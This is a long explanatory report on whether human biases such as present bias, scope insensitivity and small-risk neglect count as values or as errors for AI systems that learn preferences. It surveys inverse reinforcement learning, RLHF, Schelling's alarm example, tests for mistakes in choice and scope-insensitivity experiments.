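# Scope insensitivity, hyperbolic discounting and neglect of small risks: human values or human errors for an AI to learn?

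## What is the question, and why must a system that learns human values answer it?

An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs some account of what that person wants, and most methods start from what people choose, say or approve of. But human choices contain regular patterns that psychologists usually call biases. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, have not settled whether such a pattern is part of what people care about or a fault in how they pursue it.

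At ten in the evening, a person sets an alarm for six. At six they switch it off and sleep until seven, though nothing happened overnight to change the reasons for getting up. An AI assistant that runs the household has a record of both choices. If the person switches off the alarm again tomorrow, the assistant can either leave it off or ring it again, louder. Should it follow the choice made in the evening or the one made in the morning?

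The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, put this sleeper among his examples of people who behave "as if two selves were alternately in command". He took care to mark the problem off from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who expects to want a film on television tonight normally makes sure the hotel room has a television. In the troublesome case, the person expects to want the film and for that reason asks for a room without one. The usual name for the trouble is time inconsistency: reversing a planned choice when its moment comes, although one has learned nothing new. (Had the sleeper read at six that the morning's meeting was off, going back to sleep would have been plain good sense.)

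Most bystanders side with the evening self who sets the alarm over the morning self who wants to stay in bed, and so did Schelling. The self in bed is not fully alert and cannot picture what being late will be like. Schelling then asked whether the self who sets the alarm fully appreciates the discomfort of getting up. He answered yes, but noticed that he was not in bed at the time. He observed that he writes only when awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". The people who design AI assistants presumably also work while awake, so their judgments may leave out that self too.

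The alarm is a small example of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave the podcast host Daniel Filan another example. Shah might prefer two chocolates in thirty-one days to one in thirty, but once the thirty days are up, he might take one chocolate now instead of waiting a day for two.

Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit at nearly the same amount no matter how many people, animals or places it covers. For example, a donor might give £20 to repair one village's well but only £22 to repair a hundred wells.

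Neglecting a small risk means treating a low probability as if it were zero. A driver who leaves the seat belt off for a short trip, assuming nothing will happen, may be doing this.

### Values, errors and heuristics

In this report, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake and that an AI serving that person should help bring about. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Money is mostly not a value in this sense, because people want it for what it buys.

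A choice is an error if it departs from the chooser's own values, not the theorist's, because of faulty belief, calculation, attention or self-control. If the donor wants as many villages as possible to have water, giving £22 for a hundred wells looks like an error. It may not be one if the donor mainly wants to have done a fair share this month, and the record of gifts alone is consistent with either aim.

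A heuristic is a simple rule of judgment that saves computation and is accurate enough in the situations where it developed. "Ignore remote dangers" is a decent heuristic for someone who has many small decisions to make. It leads to errors when the danger is large and the precaution would take almost no effort or money.

Preferences are different again, and much of AI training uses only preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes developers who train models on people's ratings for substituting preferences for values. The example of the sleeper shows why this could matter. The person has two sincere preferences, and the assistant needs to know the values behind them.

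### One policy, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define useful terms for this. A *policy* (π) is the full description of what an agent does in each situation, such as setting the alarm at ten and switching it off at six. A *reward function* (R) assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the agent. A *planner* (p) is the procedure, including its faults, that turns a reward function into behaviour, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R from it.

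Here are three ways to do that for the alarm. Suppose first that the extra hour in bed is worth 4 to the person, and an hour's early work is worth 6, felt at nine when the work is finished. Suppose also that the planner discounts hyperbolically, multiplying a reward at a delay of t hours by 1/(1+kt), with k = 1. At ten in the evening, the hour in bed is eight hours off and counts for 4/9, or 0.44. The finished work is eleven hours off and counts for 6/12, or 0.50, so the person sets the alarm. At six, the bed counts for its full 4 and the work for 6/4, or 1.5, so the person stays in bed when the alarm goes off. An exponential discounter, who multiplies by a constant factor γ for each hour of delay, would compare 4 with 6γ³ both times and make the same choice. On this account, the reward function assigns more value to getting up, and the error is in the planner.

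Now suppose that the hour in bed is worth 6 and the work is worth 4. The person also likes being woken and finding there is an hour left to sleep, which is worth 1. A planner who makes no mistakes sets the alarm and then switches it off, for a total of 7. Getting up when it rings would total 5, and sleeping through without an alarm would total 6.

We could also keep the values of 6 for staying in bed and 4 for getting up, drop the pleasure of being woken, and assume the person makes the mistake in the evening. At ten o'clock, they have forgotten how good bed feels at six in the morning and value it at only 3, so they set the alarm. In the morning, they correct the mistake by staying in bed.

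The policy is the same in all three cases, but the helpful response differs. The first person would want a louder alarm, the contented sleeper wants to be left alone, and the forgetful one could use a reminder at bedtime. Placing the clock across the room, a trick that Schelling mentions, would be evidence against the contented sleeper, but only to an observer who already assumes that people do this to make themselves get up. The same ambiguity arises for any policy, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two.

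### Where an AI system meets the problem

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It requires an assumption about how people choose their actions, usually that they pick the best option, perhaps with some random slips. A system that assumes this and watches the sleeper every morning will conclude that the sleeper wants to stay in bed. Shah told Filan that, more generally, when people make the same mistake every time, a model that allows only for random slips will infer that they wanted the result.

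Allowing for systematic faults helps only if someone can say what they are. Owain Evans, a researcher who has worked on such models, illustrated the difficulty in an interview reported in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018). Suppose you promised to clean the house and then could not resist a last-minute party. Evans asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Modelling people as imperfect pursuers of their goals does not answer his question, because it gives no guidance on separating the good part of human decisions from the bad part, as Christiano notes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Hyperbolic discounters pose a further difficulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the behaviour of such people generally does not determine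 the best policy for them.

Commercial systems that learn from behaviour already face a version of this problem. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music service at work, meaning to listen to calm music. The person makes a considered choice about whether to open the service and what to play first, but quicker impulses govern how long they listen as it plays one item after another. If the platform gains most from the items that hold people longest, and the person keeps coming back regardless, it has no incentive to recommend music that would be better for them.

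Most large language models learn in part from ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has a planner in it too, though a very thin one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write out the standard form:

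P(rater prefers answer 1) = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and β measures how reliably raters pick the better one. With β = 1 and a difference of 1 in reward, the rater picks the better answer about 73% of the time. In practice developers usually hold β fixed, which treats all rater mistakes as random noise. If raters share a bias, for example towards advice with immediate benefits, it enters the scores as though it were something they valued. Horter and colleagues mention both hyperbolic discounting and scope insensitivity as patterns that could enter this way. Their remedy assumes that people have true preferences, which biases obscure. That assumption is reasonable for a question with a right answer, but much less obvious for the sleeper, who may not have a settled preference beneath the two we observe.

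*Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that learning from behaviour and learning from ratings both treat human preferences as a single objective whose authority does not change over time. The alarm example contradicts this premise because the person's preference changes overnight.

The other route is to ask what people would want under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In another sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's *volition*. He proposes that an AI act on people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more and thought better.

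Extrapolation is easy in the diamond case, since Fred lacks one fact and would thank whoever supplied it. It is harder for the sleeper, who already has the facts. Somebody has to decide whether the improved sleeper still feels the pull of the warm bed when asked, or whether better thinking has already removed it. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, names severe hyperbolic discounting among the reasons why people prefer things that harm them, and considers having AI follow informed and rational preferences instead. He concedes that this means applying "a corrective lens or filter" to observed preferences, and that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. With extrapolation, someone still has to separate values from errors, now by choosing the lens instead of by modelling the planner.

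### Irrational, disowned, or unfit for an AI

People who argue about whether present bias is "really" a bias are often asking different questions. One may be asking whether the pattern is *irrational*, meaning that it breaks some norm of sound choice. Data on behaviour won't settle that question. *A New Argument for EDU*, a philosophical paper on exponential discounting, points out that people often fall short of their norms, so the finding that they discount hyperbolically does not by itself challenge exponential discounting as a norm. Such a challenge has to come from argument, and the paper lists several authors who have made one.

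Someone else may be asking whether the person would *disown* the pattern. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a viewer who keeps watching one kind of video, thinks it is a waste of time, and would rather have the service recommend something else. This wish is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about which desires to have or act on. The viewer could satisfy the unwanted appetite efficiently without breaking any rule of rational choice. Equally, a donor could agree that the case against scope insensitivity is good and still want to give to the single child in the photograph.

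Whether an AI should have the pattern among its own goals is a further question. A parent cares more about one child than about the rest of the city, and on reflection is glad to, but a system that allots the city's hospital beds should not share that preference. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further. They argue that developers should deliberately keep some widespread human preferences out of AI, even coherent and locally legitimate ones, because such preferences often damage the societies that hold them. They propose competence instead, bounded by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. One can doubt that list (they discuss the objection that it is culturally loaded) and still accept that showing people really do value something does not settle what an AI should aim at.

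### Copying, predicting and endorsing

An AI system *predicts* a pattern in a person's choices when its model of the person includes that pattern. For example, an assistant might expect its owner to miss the alarm and therefore book the taxi for half past seven. The system *copies* the pattern when its own choices show it, as when the assistant puts off its own tedious jobs in the same way. It *endorses* the pattern when it treats the pattern as part of what the person values, as when the assistant concludes that its owner wants to sleep late and stops setting the alarm.

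People often predict others' errors without copying them. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) notes that eighteen-month-old infants already seem to allow for other people's errors when inferring their goals, and can therefore help them. A good assistant would need an accurate model of present bias even if present bias is entirely an error. A reward model with a fixed β can record raters' preference for quick payoffs only in the reward itself, so anything it learns to predict about that preference also becomes part of what it rewards.

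### What an agent wants and how it decides

A chess program designed to win will still take a pawn and lose the game six moves later if it runs on a slow computer and can search only a few moves ahead. On a faster computer, the same program searches further and leaves the pawn alone. A spectator watching the slow computer might think the program values pawns more than winning. If a programmer made that guess the program's goal, it would keep taking pawns on any computer, however fast.

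The same distinction applies to people, since a shortcut may be part of how someone decides without being part of what they ultimately want. Moral philosophers have long distinguished a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Brad Hooker argues that consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, should tell people to decide mostly by rules. Act-consequentialists accept rules for making decisions but deny that rules have any part in what makes an act right, a combination Hooker thinks can cause problems. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* likewise distinguishes accepting a standard of right and wrong from consciously calculating with it.

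If present bias or neglect of small risks is a shortcut of this sort, an AI has less reason to inherit it. Horter and colleagues observe that language models do not face the limits on time and resources that encourage such shortcuts in people. Language models have other limits and will need some shortcuts, but not necessarily the human ones.

Showing that a pattern began as a shortcut does not prove that it isn't a value. *Terminal Bias*, a post from early 2012 on the forum LessWrong, argues against one form of risk aversion, which is always choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule takes far less computation than weighing every outcome by its probability, and it does well against a clever opponent, so the author concludes that people who count it among their ultimate values have mistaken a tool for a goal. The author then applies the same reasoning to love, which plausibly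 also began as a rough solution to a problem that game theory might solve better, but finds the argument frightening in this case and thinks love still seems worth protecting.

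## What tests have been proposed for telling a preference from a mistake?

A pattern's origin as a shortcut does not settle whether it is a value, so economists and philosophers have looked for tests they can apply to the choices or to the person who made them. For a long time, economists had little use for such a test because their standard method, *revealed preference*, left no room for mistakes. In Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen explains that if you pick apples at the store, you prefer apples, and it sounds crazy for someone to tell you that you actually like oranges more. This method works as long as a person's choices agree with each other. When they don't, the person has revealed two conflicting preferences, and anyone who wants to help has to deal with the conflict.

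### Consistency

Under the consistency test, a set of preferences contains a mistake if it breaks a rule of coherence. The best-known rule is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The usual argument for this rule is the money pump.

Suppose Anna prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, the sea to a city break, and the city break to the mountains, and would pay £10 to swap any of these for the one she prefers to it. She starts with a ticket for the city break. A travel agent offers to swap it for the sea ticket for £10, then to swap the sea ticket for the mountain ticket for another £10, and then to swap the mountain ticket for the city break ticket for another £10. Anna accepts each offer, and ends up with the ticket she started with and £30 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the agent can repeat the same three trades.

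This argument is attractive because nobody has to judge Anna's taste in holidays. Her own preferences lead to the loss, and presumably she would rather have the ticket and the £30 than the ticket alone.

A similar argument about beliefs is called a Dutch book. In the essay *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Scott Alexander imagines believing that a coin has a 66% chance of landing heads and a 66% chance of landing tails. To someone with those beliefs, a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails looks about fair, and so does the same bet with heads and tails swapped. Anyone who takes both bets loses $1 however the coin lands.

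But perhaps Anna likes swapping tickets. If an afternoon of haggling is worth more than £30 to her, the travel agent is selling her entertainment, not exploiting her. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that people enjoy coffee might think cafés were money-pumping their regulars, who pay £3 every morning and leave with nothing. To call Anna's trades a mistake, we must already know that she doesn't care about going round the loop. We can't learn that from the trades, and it is the kind of thing we wanted the test to find out.

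The money pump also misses people whose preferences are incoherent but who don't trade. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention someone who never exchanges anything, whatever is on offer. No ranking of the tickets would explain her behaviour, since she keeps whichever one she gets, but nobody can take a penny from her. Alexander makes the same point about the coin. A person who believes in both 66% chances but refuses the bets is safe, and he thinks people manage this surprisingly often.

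There is a simpler argument against Anna's preferences. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, starts from the idea that it is rational to choose an option only if you prefer no other available option to it. If all three tickets are available, Anna will prefer one of the others to whichever she takes, so she has no rational choice. This argument doesn't involve haggling with a travel agent, so she can't defend her preferences by saying she enjoys it.

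So cyclical preferences do seem to be a problem for the person who has them. But the consistency test can't identify which preference is faulty. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. The median value was $7.12. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median value was $3.12. Both groups could take home the same things. Infante and colleagues grant that the gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

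The test also depends on how finely we describe the options. *Human values and cyclical preferences*, a set of working notes, gives the example of a traveller who goes from one city to a second, then a third, and back to the first. This looks like a cycle until we add the dates, which make the two stays in the first city different options. With enough detail, no two options are the same and nobody is inconsistent, so somebody has to decide which details matter.

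### Revision

Under the revision test, a choice is a mistake if the chooser would change it once they understood how it conflicts with a principle they accept. This has an advantage over the consistency test, since the chooser decides whether to give up the choice or the principle.

The classic case involves the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by how good their outcomes are, weighted by probability. The economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain money. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and he preferred the chance at the larger prize. Many people have this same pair of preferences, which contradicts Savage's own theory.

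To see why, imagine that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets settles every gamble:

| Ticket drawn | Problem 1: safe | Problem 1: risky | Problem 2: smaller prize | Problem 2: bigger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so they give no reason to prefer either one. The two problems are identical on the other eleven tickets. Looking at it this way, Savage found that he would not give up a sure $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He switched his answer to the second problem and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

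In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a three-stage laboratory experiment to see whether other people do the same. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

First, the subjects looked at six rules from decision theory, drawn with coloured circles that stood for lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or would rather choose themselves, with real money depending on the answer. To check that subjects weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, for example "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A".

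Next, the subjects chose between lotteries in 33 problems, which the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 from a set of three lotteries, then choose a 40% chance of $6 over it once the third lottery is removed. This breaks the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice.

Finally, each subject saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were.

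About 85% of subjects accepted each sensible rule, and about 10% accepted its opposite. Accepting a rule didn't help subjects follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be chance. In 47% of the 468 conflicts, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the remaining 3% they did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

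On its face, this is good evidence that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. When people did resolve a conflict, they sided with the rule nearly 80% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules.

The revision rate varied widely between rules. Subjects changed their lottery choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about removing an unwanted option, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence, which the Allais answers break. Independence says that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery. The lowest rate, 29%, was for the rule that you should take a lottery if, for every prize level, it gives you a better chance of winning at least that much. Yet 90% of subjects accepted this rule, more than any other, and it is hard to believe they had good reasons for breaking it. Nielsen and Rehbeck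 note that the rules with the lowest revision rates all involve mixtures of lotteries, which may simply be hard to follow. Tiredness probably played a part too. In a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to choose for oneself instead of using the rule, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

So a refusal to revise doesn't show that a choice reflects a value. A follow-up with 500 people online gives some reason to doubt that a revision shows the choice was a mistake. It tested only independence and its opposite. When subjects saw that their lottery choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, which makes no sense, the figures were 31% and 22%. At least in this setting, people were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite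 rule as to fit independence.

The follow-up also included puzzles that measure whether people stop to question their first answer. Those who scored below average changed their lotteries to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people revised mainly because they thought clearly and spotted their error, we would expect the opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, and do not conclude that breaking the rules is always a mistake.

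Savage's own revision is also less decisive than it looks. Infante and colleagues point out that he introduced a third choice, between the sure $500,000 and the ten-in-eleven chance, and used it to settle the other two because he felt more confident about it. There is nothing wrong with that, but someone who felt more confident about their answer to the second problem could have kept it and changed the first, and would have been just as consistent.

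### Endorsement

Under the endorsement test, a tendency is a mistake if the person would disown it after seeing it accurately described. In Alexander's example, Bob says ten years is a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, when he has forgotten that question, he says five years is fair for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. He gives the same answers if he forgets and is asked again.

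Alexander supposes that we could write an equation that predicts Bob's sentencing very well. It might have terms for the amount stolen and the thief's wealth, but also for how much Bob has eaten in the last six hours and whether the local sports team won. The equation passes the consistency test, because it gives exactly one sentence for each combination of facts. But Bob would be horrified by it, and would have brain surgery to get rid of it if he could. Alexander is therefore reluctant to call it a preference, and would rather say that Bob has *tendencies*, including some towards fairness and compassion. The tendencies that come closest to being preferences are those that survive when Bob adjusts them against each other. Some philosophers have turned this idea into a theory of what value is.

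This seems right about the sandwich and the sports team, but less clearly so about the thief's wealth. One commenter on the essay pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob pictured the same, he may have been punishing violence. An equation with a term for wealth would then predict his answers but misdescribe his reasons, so his horror at it would be no evidence about whether ten years was a mistake. The endorsement test therefore depends on an accurate description, which requires knowing what Bob was responding to.

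Almost any human attachment also looks bad when written as an equation. Parents might well recoil from a formula for their love that included the roundness of their baby's face, yet go on loving the baby without feeling that they had made a mistake.

Alexander suggests that people endorse consistency and fairness partly because it is useful to be seen to do so. A police chief who frees a friend and announces that he doesn't much value consistency will soon lose his job. People may therefore disown a preference in public only because admitting to it would harm them, even though they still hold it.

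Even if Bob sincerely disowns his sentences, we still don't know what to replace them with. He could raise the fund manager's to fifteen years or cut the homeless man's to one.

### Irrelevant framing

People often choose differently when the same options come in a different order or with a different default. Economists call such features of the situation the *frame*. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting option x as better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y, in any frame, when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the rule ranks neither above the other.

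If someone picks an option in any frame that counts, the rule never ranks another available option above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. They also prove that their rule never ranks options in a cycle, even for someone like Anna. Suppose she takes the mountains when all three tickets are available. Then she never picks the sea when the mountains are available, or the city when the sea is available, so the rule ranks the mountains above the sea and the sea above the city. She picks the city over the mountains when those are the only two tickets, but the mountains when all three are available, so the rule doesn't rank the city against the mountains and there is no cycle.

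The drawback is that the rule can't rank two options if a person's choice between them reverses even once. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule can't determine whether the shopper is better off with strawberry jam or with no jam. Similarly, if one person valued the mug at both $7.12 and $3.12, depending on how someone asked, the rule couldn't determine whether that person would be better off with the mug or with $5. Bernheim and Rangel concede that when choices conflict badly, the ranking may be "extremely coarse".

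Someone also has to decide what belongs to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that it includes anything that concerns the act of choosing but not the experience that follows. A car's colour is part of the option, because a red car is still red if someone else picks it for you, but whether the dealer mentioned the red car first is part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel also count the time of the choice as part of the frame, whereas economists who study present bias often side with the long-run plan.

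To reach a verdict in more cases, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no cars and step into the road in front of traffic from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over, because they choose differently when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under a misunderstanding and contradicted by choices made without it. They would accept evidence from psychology and brain science about when people misunderstand their options.

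This test works well for the pedestrians, but many reversals involve no obvious misunderstanding. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. More of them picked unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even though they knew what the snacks were whatever time they chose.

Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea of asking the workers which of their two choices to respect, because the answer would be just one more choice. It too would be made at some time of day, by someone who is or isn't hungry. We would need a reason to give it more weight than the other choices, and asking the workers for that reason would lead to a further choice, and so on without end.

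The same difficulty affects the revision and endorsement tests. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects revised their choices while looking at a screen with the rule next to their answers, and Bob is looking at an equation, so we need a reason to give these responses more weight than earlier ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reason is that the subjects now have strictly more information. This is a good reason when the person had overlooked something, but a weaker one when they knew all the facts both times and were simply in a different mood.

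### Preference purification

To get a full ranking of a person's options, many economists use a method called *preference purification*. They find the mistakes in the person's choices, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and treat the result as what the person really prefers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

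Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker worked out a mathematical version for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict each other. The doctor fits a model to them that allows for distorted weights on probabilities and extra weight on losses, then resets those two features to the values expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the doctor keeps the reward function and discards the planner's faults, having decided in advance what those faults are.

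Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes that each person contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that a psychological shell around this agent distorts those preferences when the person acts. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. There is no particular reason to think that even the slow, reflective thinking some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. Reflective thinking evolved later and seems to work mainly by helping automatic thinking when it runs into trouble.

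Their best argument is a thought experiment. Joe takes whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter, the cream cake or the fruit. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. Would SuperReasoner choose the same food wherever it was on the counter?

SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better overall. He still has Joe's feelings, so he feels drawn to whichever is at the front. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of good reasoning by taking it. If a rational person had to have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had it all along.

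They make a similar complaint about the doctor's model, which treats people who give the Allais answers as if they had the probabilities wrong. But someone who is told that the chance of getting nothing is 1% will say 1% when asked, so it is not obvious where the error is.

Infante and colleagues accept that people sometimes make mistakes, as when some households pay more than they need to for electricity because the tariffs are complicated. Every supplier sells the same electricity, so price alone is enough to rank the tariffs, but there is no similar way to rank cakes and apples.

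The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, replied that it doesn't need to assume an inner agent. His example is someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, binges anyway and regrets it every time. He argued that we need no theory about what goes on inside her to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that the example makes sense only if we do assume an inner agent.

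Hausman's argument seems stronger, at least in this case, because the verdict rests on her real concern for her health and her real regret. But the verdict gives her regret more authority than her binge, so it relies on the endorsement test again. Joe's case is harder because he has no regrets for the doctor or the economist to appeal to.

A more general reply defines purified preferences as those the person would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise changed as little as possible. This needs no inner agent either, but more than one set of preferences may fit the definition. We could make Joe coherent by having him always prefer fruit or always prefer cake, and neither may be the smaller change. So even if Joe ought to have a definite preference, the definition may not determine which one.

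Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest view of what the doctor is doing. Economists who study where unemployed people live have to assign each person to one place, so when someone has two homes they pick one, without claiming to have discovered where that person truly lives. A doctor could tidy up a patient's answers in the same spirit, because someone has to choose a treatment. An AI system acting for a person will often be in this position, and could do the same as long as it doesn't later mistake the tidied answers for the person's own view.

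### Can the frame matter?

All of this assumes that a choice shouldn't depend on how someone describes the options. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees. In his view, people prefer outcomes *as framed*, and it can be reasonable to prefer x to y under one description and y to x under another, even when you know both descriptions fit the same two outcomes.

Bermúdez's example is Macbeth, who can kill King Duncan or spare him. Macbeth prefers fulfilling his double duty to Duncan to murdering the king. He also prefers bravely taking the throne to backing away from his resolution. He knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act, so he isn't confused. Bermúdez thinks that some reasons have force only within a frame. If Macbeth steps back and considers the bare outcomes, with no talk of duty or courage, he may lose sight of what was at stake. Bermúdez does require,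 at a minimum, that the frames be consistent with each other and that none rest on false beliefs or similarly dubious sources.

Dohrn argues that Macbeth has opposed desires, as most people do, but doubts that he has opposed preferences, because a preference is what guides action once someone has weighed their desires. If Macbeth kills Duncan deliberately and with full knowledge, Dohrn sees no reason to say that he also preferred not to. Bermúdez points to Macbeth's remorse, but Dohrn replies that Macbeth may have changed his mind afterwards, or may still feel the desire he acted against. Dohrn also objects that if some reasons work only within a frame, it follows that people who ignore frames will miss those reasons, but not that preferences themselves are tied to frames.

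Dohrn's use of the word "preference" is probably clearer. But both sides accept that Macbeth responds to real considerations under each description, and that matters more to someone trying to help him than the choice of word. Treating every effect of framing as noise would discard his sense of duty along with the position of the cake on the counter. Bermúdez's condition, by contrast, is too permissive. "The cake at the front" is a true description and contradicts nothing, so the condition doesn't rule it out. Distinguishing Macbeth's duty from the cake's position requires a judgment about which features of a description give someone a reason to choose.

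Each method needs a judgment of this kind, in addition to facts about the person:

| Method | What it needs to know about the person | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choices among overlapping sets of options, and whether the person enjoys the choosing itself | Which options count as the same |
| Revision | Which principles the person accepts, and what they do on seeing a conflict | Whether the later choice outranks the earlier one |
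| Endorsement | How the person reacts to a description of their own tendency | Whether the description captures their reasons |
| Irrelevant framing | Choices among the same options in many frames | Which features belong to the frame |
| Preference purification | Enough choices to fit a model of how the person decides | Which parts of the model are faults |

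## Is insensitivity to the number affected a mistake?

The best-known evidence that people respond weakly to numbers is a survey in which the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The first group was told that the money would save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88. The first group offered 4 cents a bird, and the third less than a twentieth of a cent.

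Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* collects several such results. Residents of Toronto would pay little more to clean up every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean up the polluted lakes in one part of the province. In four western American states, protecting all 57 of the region's wilderness areas was worth just 28% more to residents than protecting a single one.

Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, so none of them contradicted themselves or failed the consistency test. To conclude from this test that someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds made a mistake, we have to assume that they would have offered about the same for 200,000 and would have stood by both answers after seeing them together. The first assumption seems likely, but the second is much less certain.

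### Experiments with human lives

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) kept the number of lives saved the same and changed the number in danger. They asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small country, choosing between aid programmes of similar cost. Two of the programmes would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each of these against a transport scheme and a jobs scheme, rather than against each other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large one −0.20. When asked outright, 44% said it was better to save the lives in the small camp, 42% saw no difference and 14% preferred the large camp.

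There could be a good reason for this. A little clean water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot, or the people it cured might catch cholera again. But only one student mentioned riots, and several of the seven who mentioned reinfection used it to argue for the large camp.

In another experiment, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About 65% of them set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Anyone who held to both figures would fund a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the first disease but refuse to fund one that saved 90,000 from the second for the same price.

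The refugee result has not replicated well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The version in which people rated one camp at a time replicated twice. But the version with the transport and jobs schemes gave the opposite result all three times, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion.

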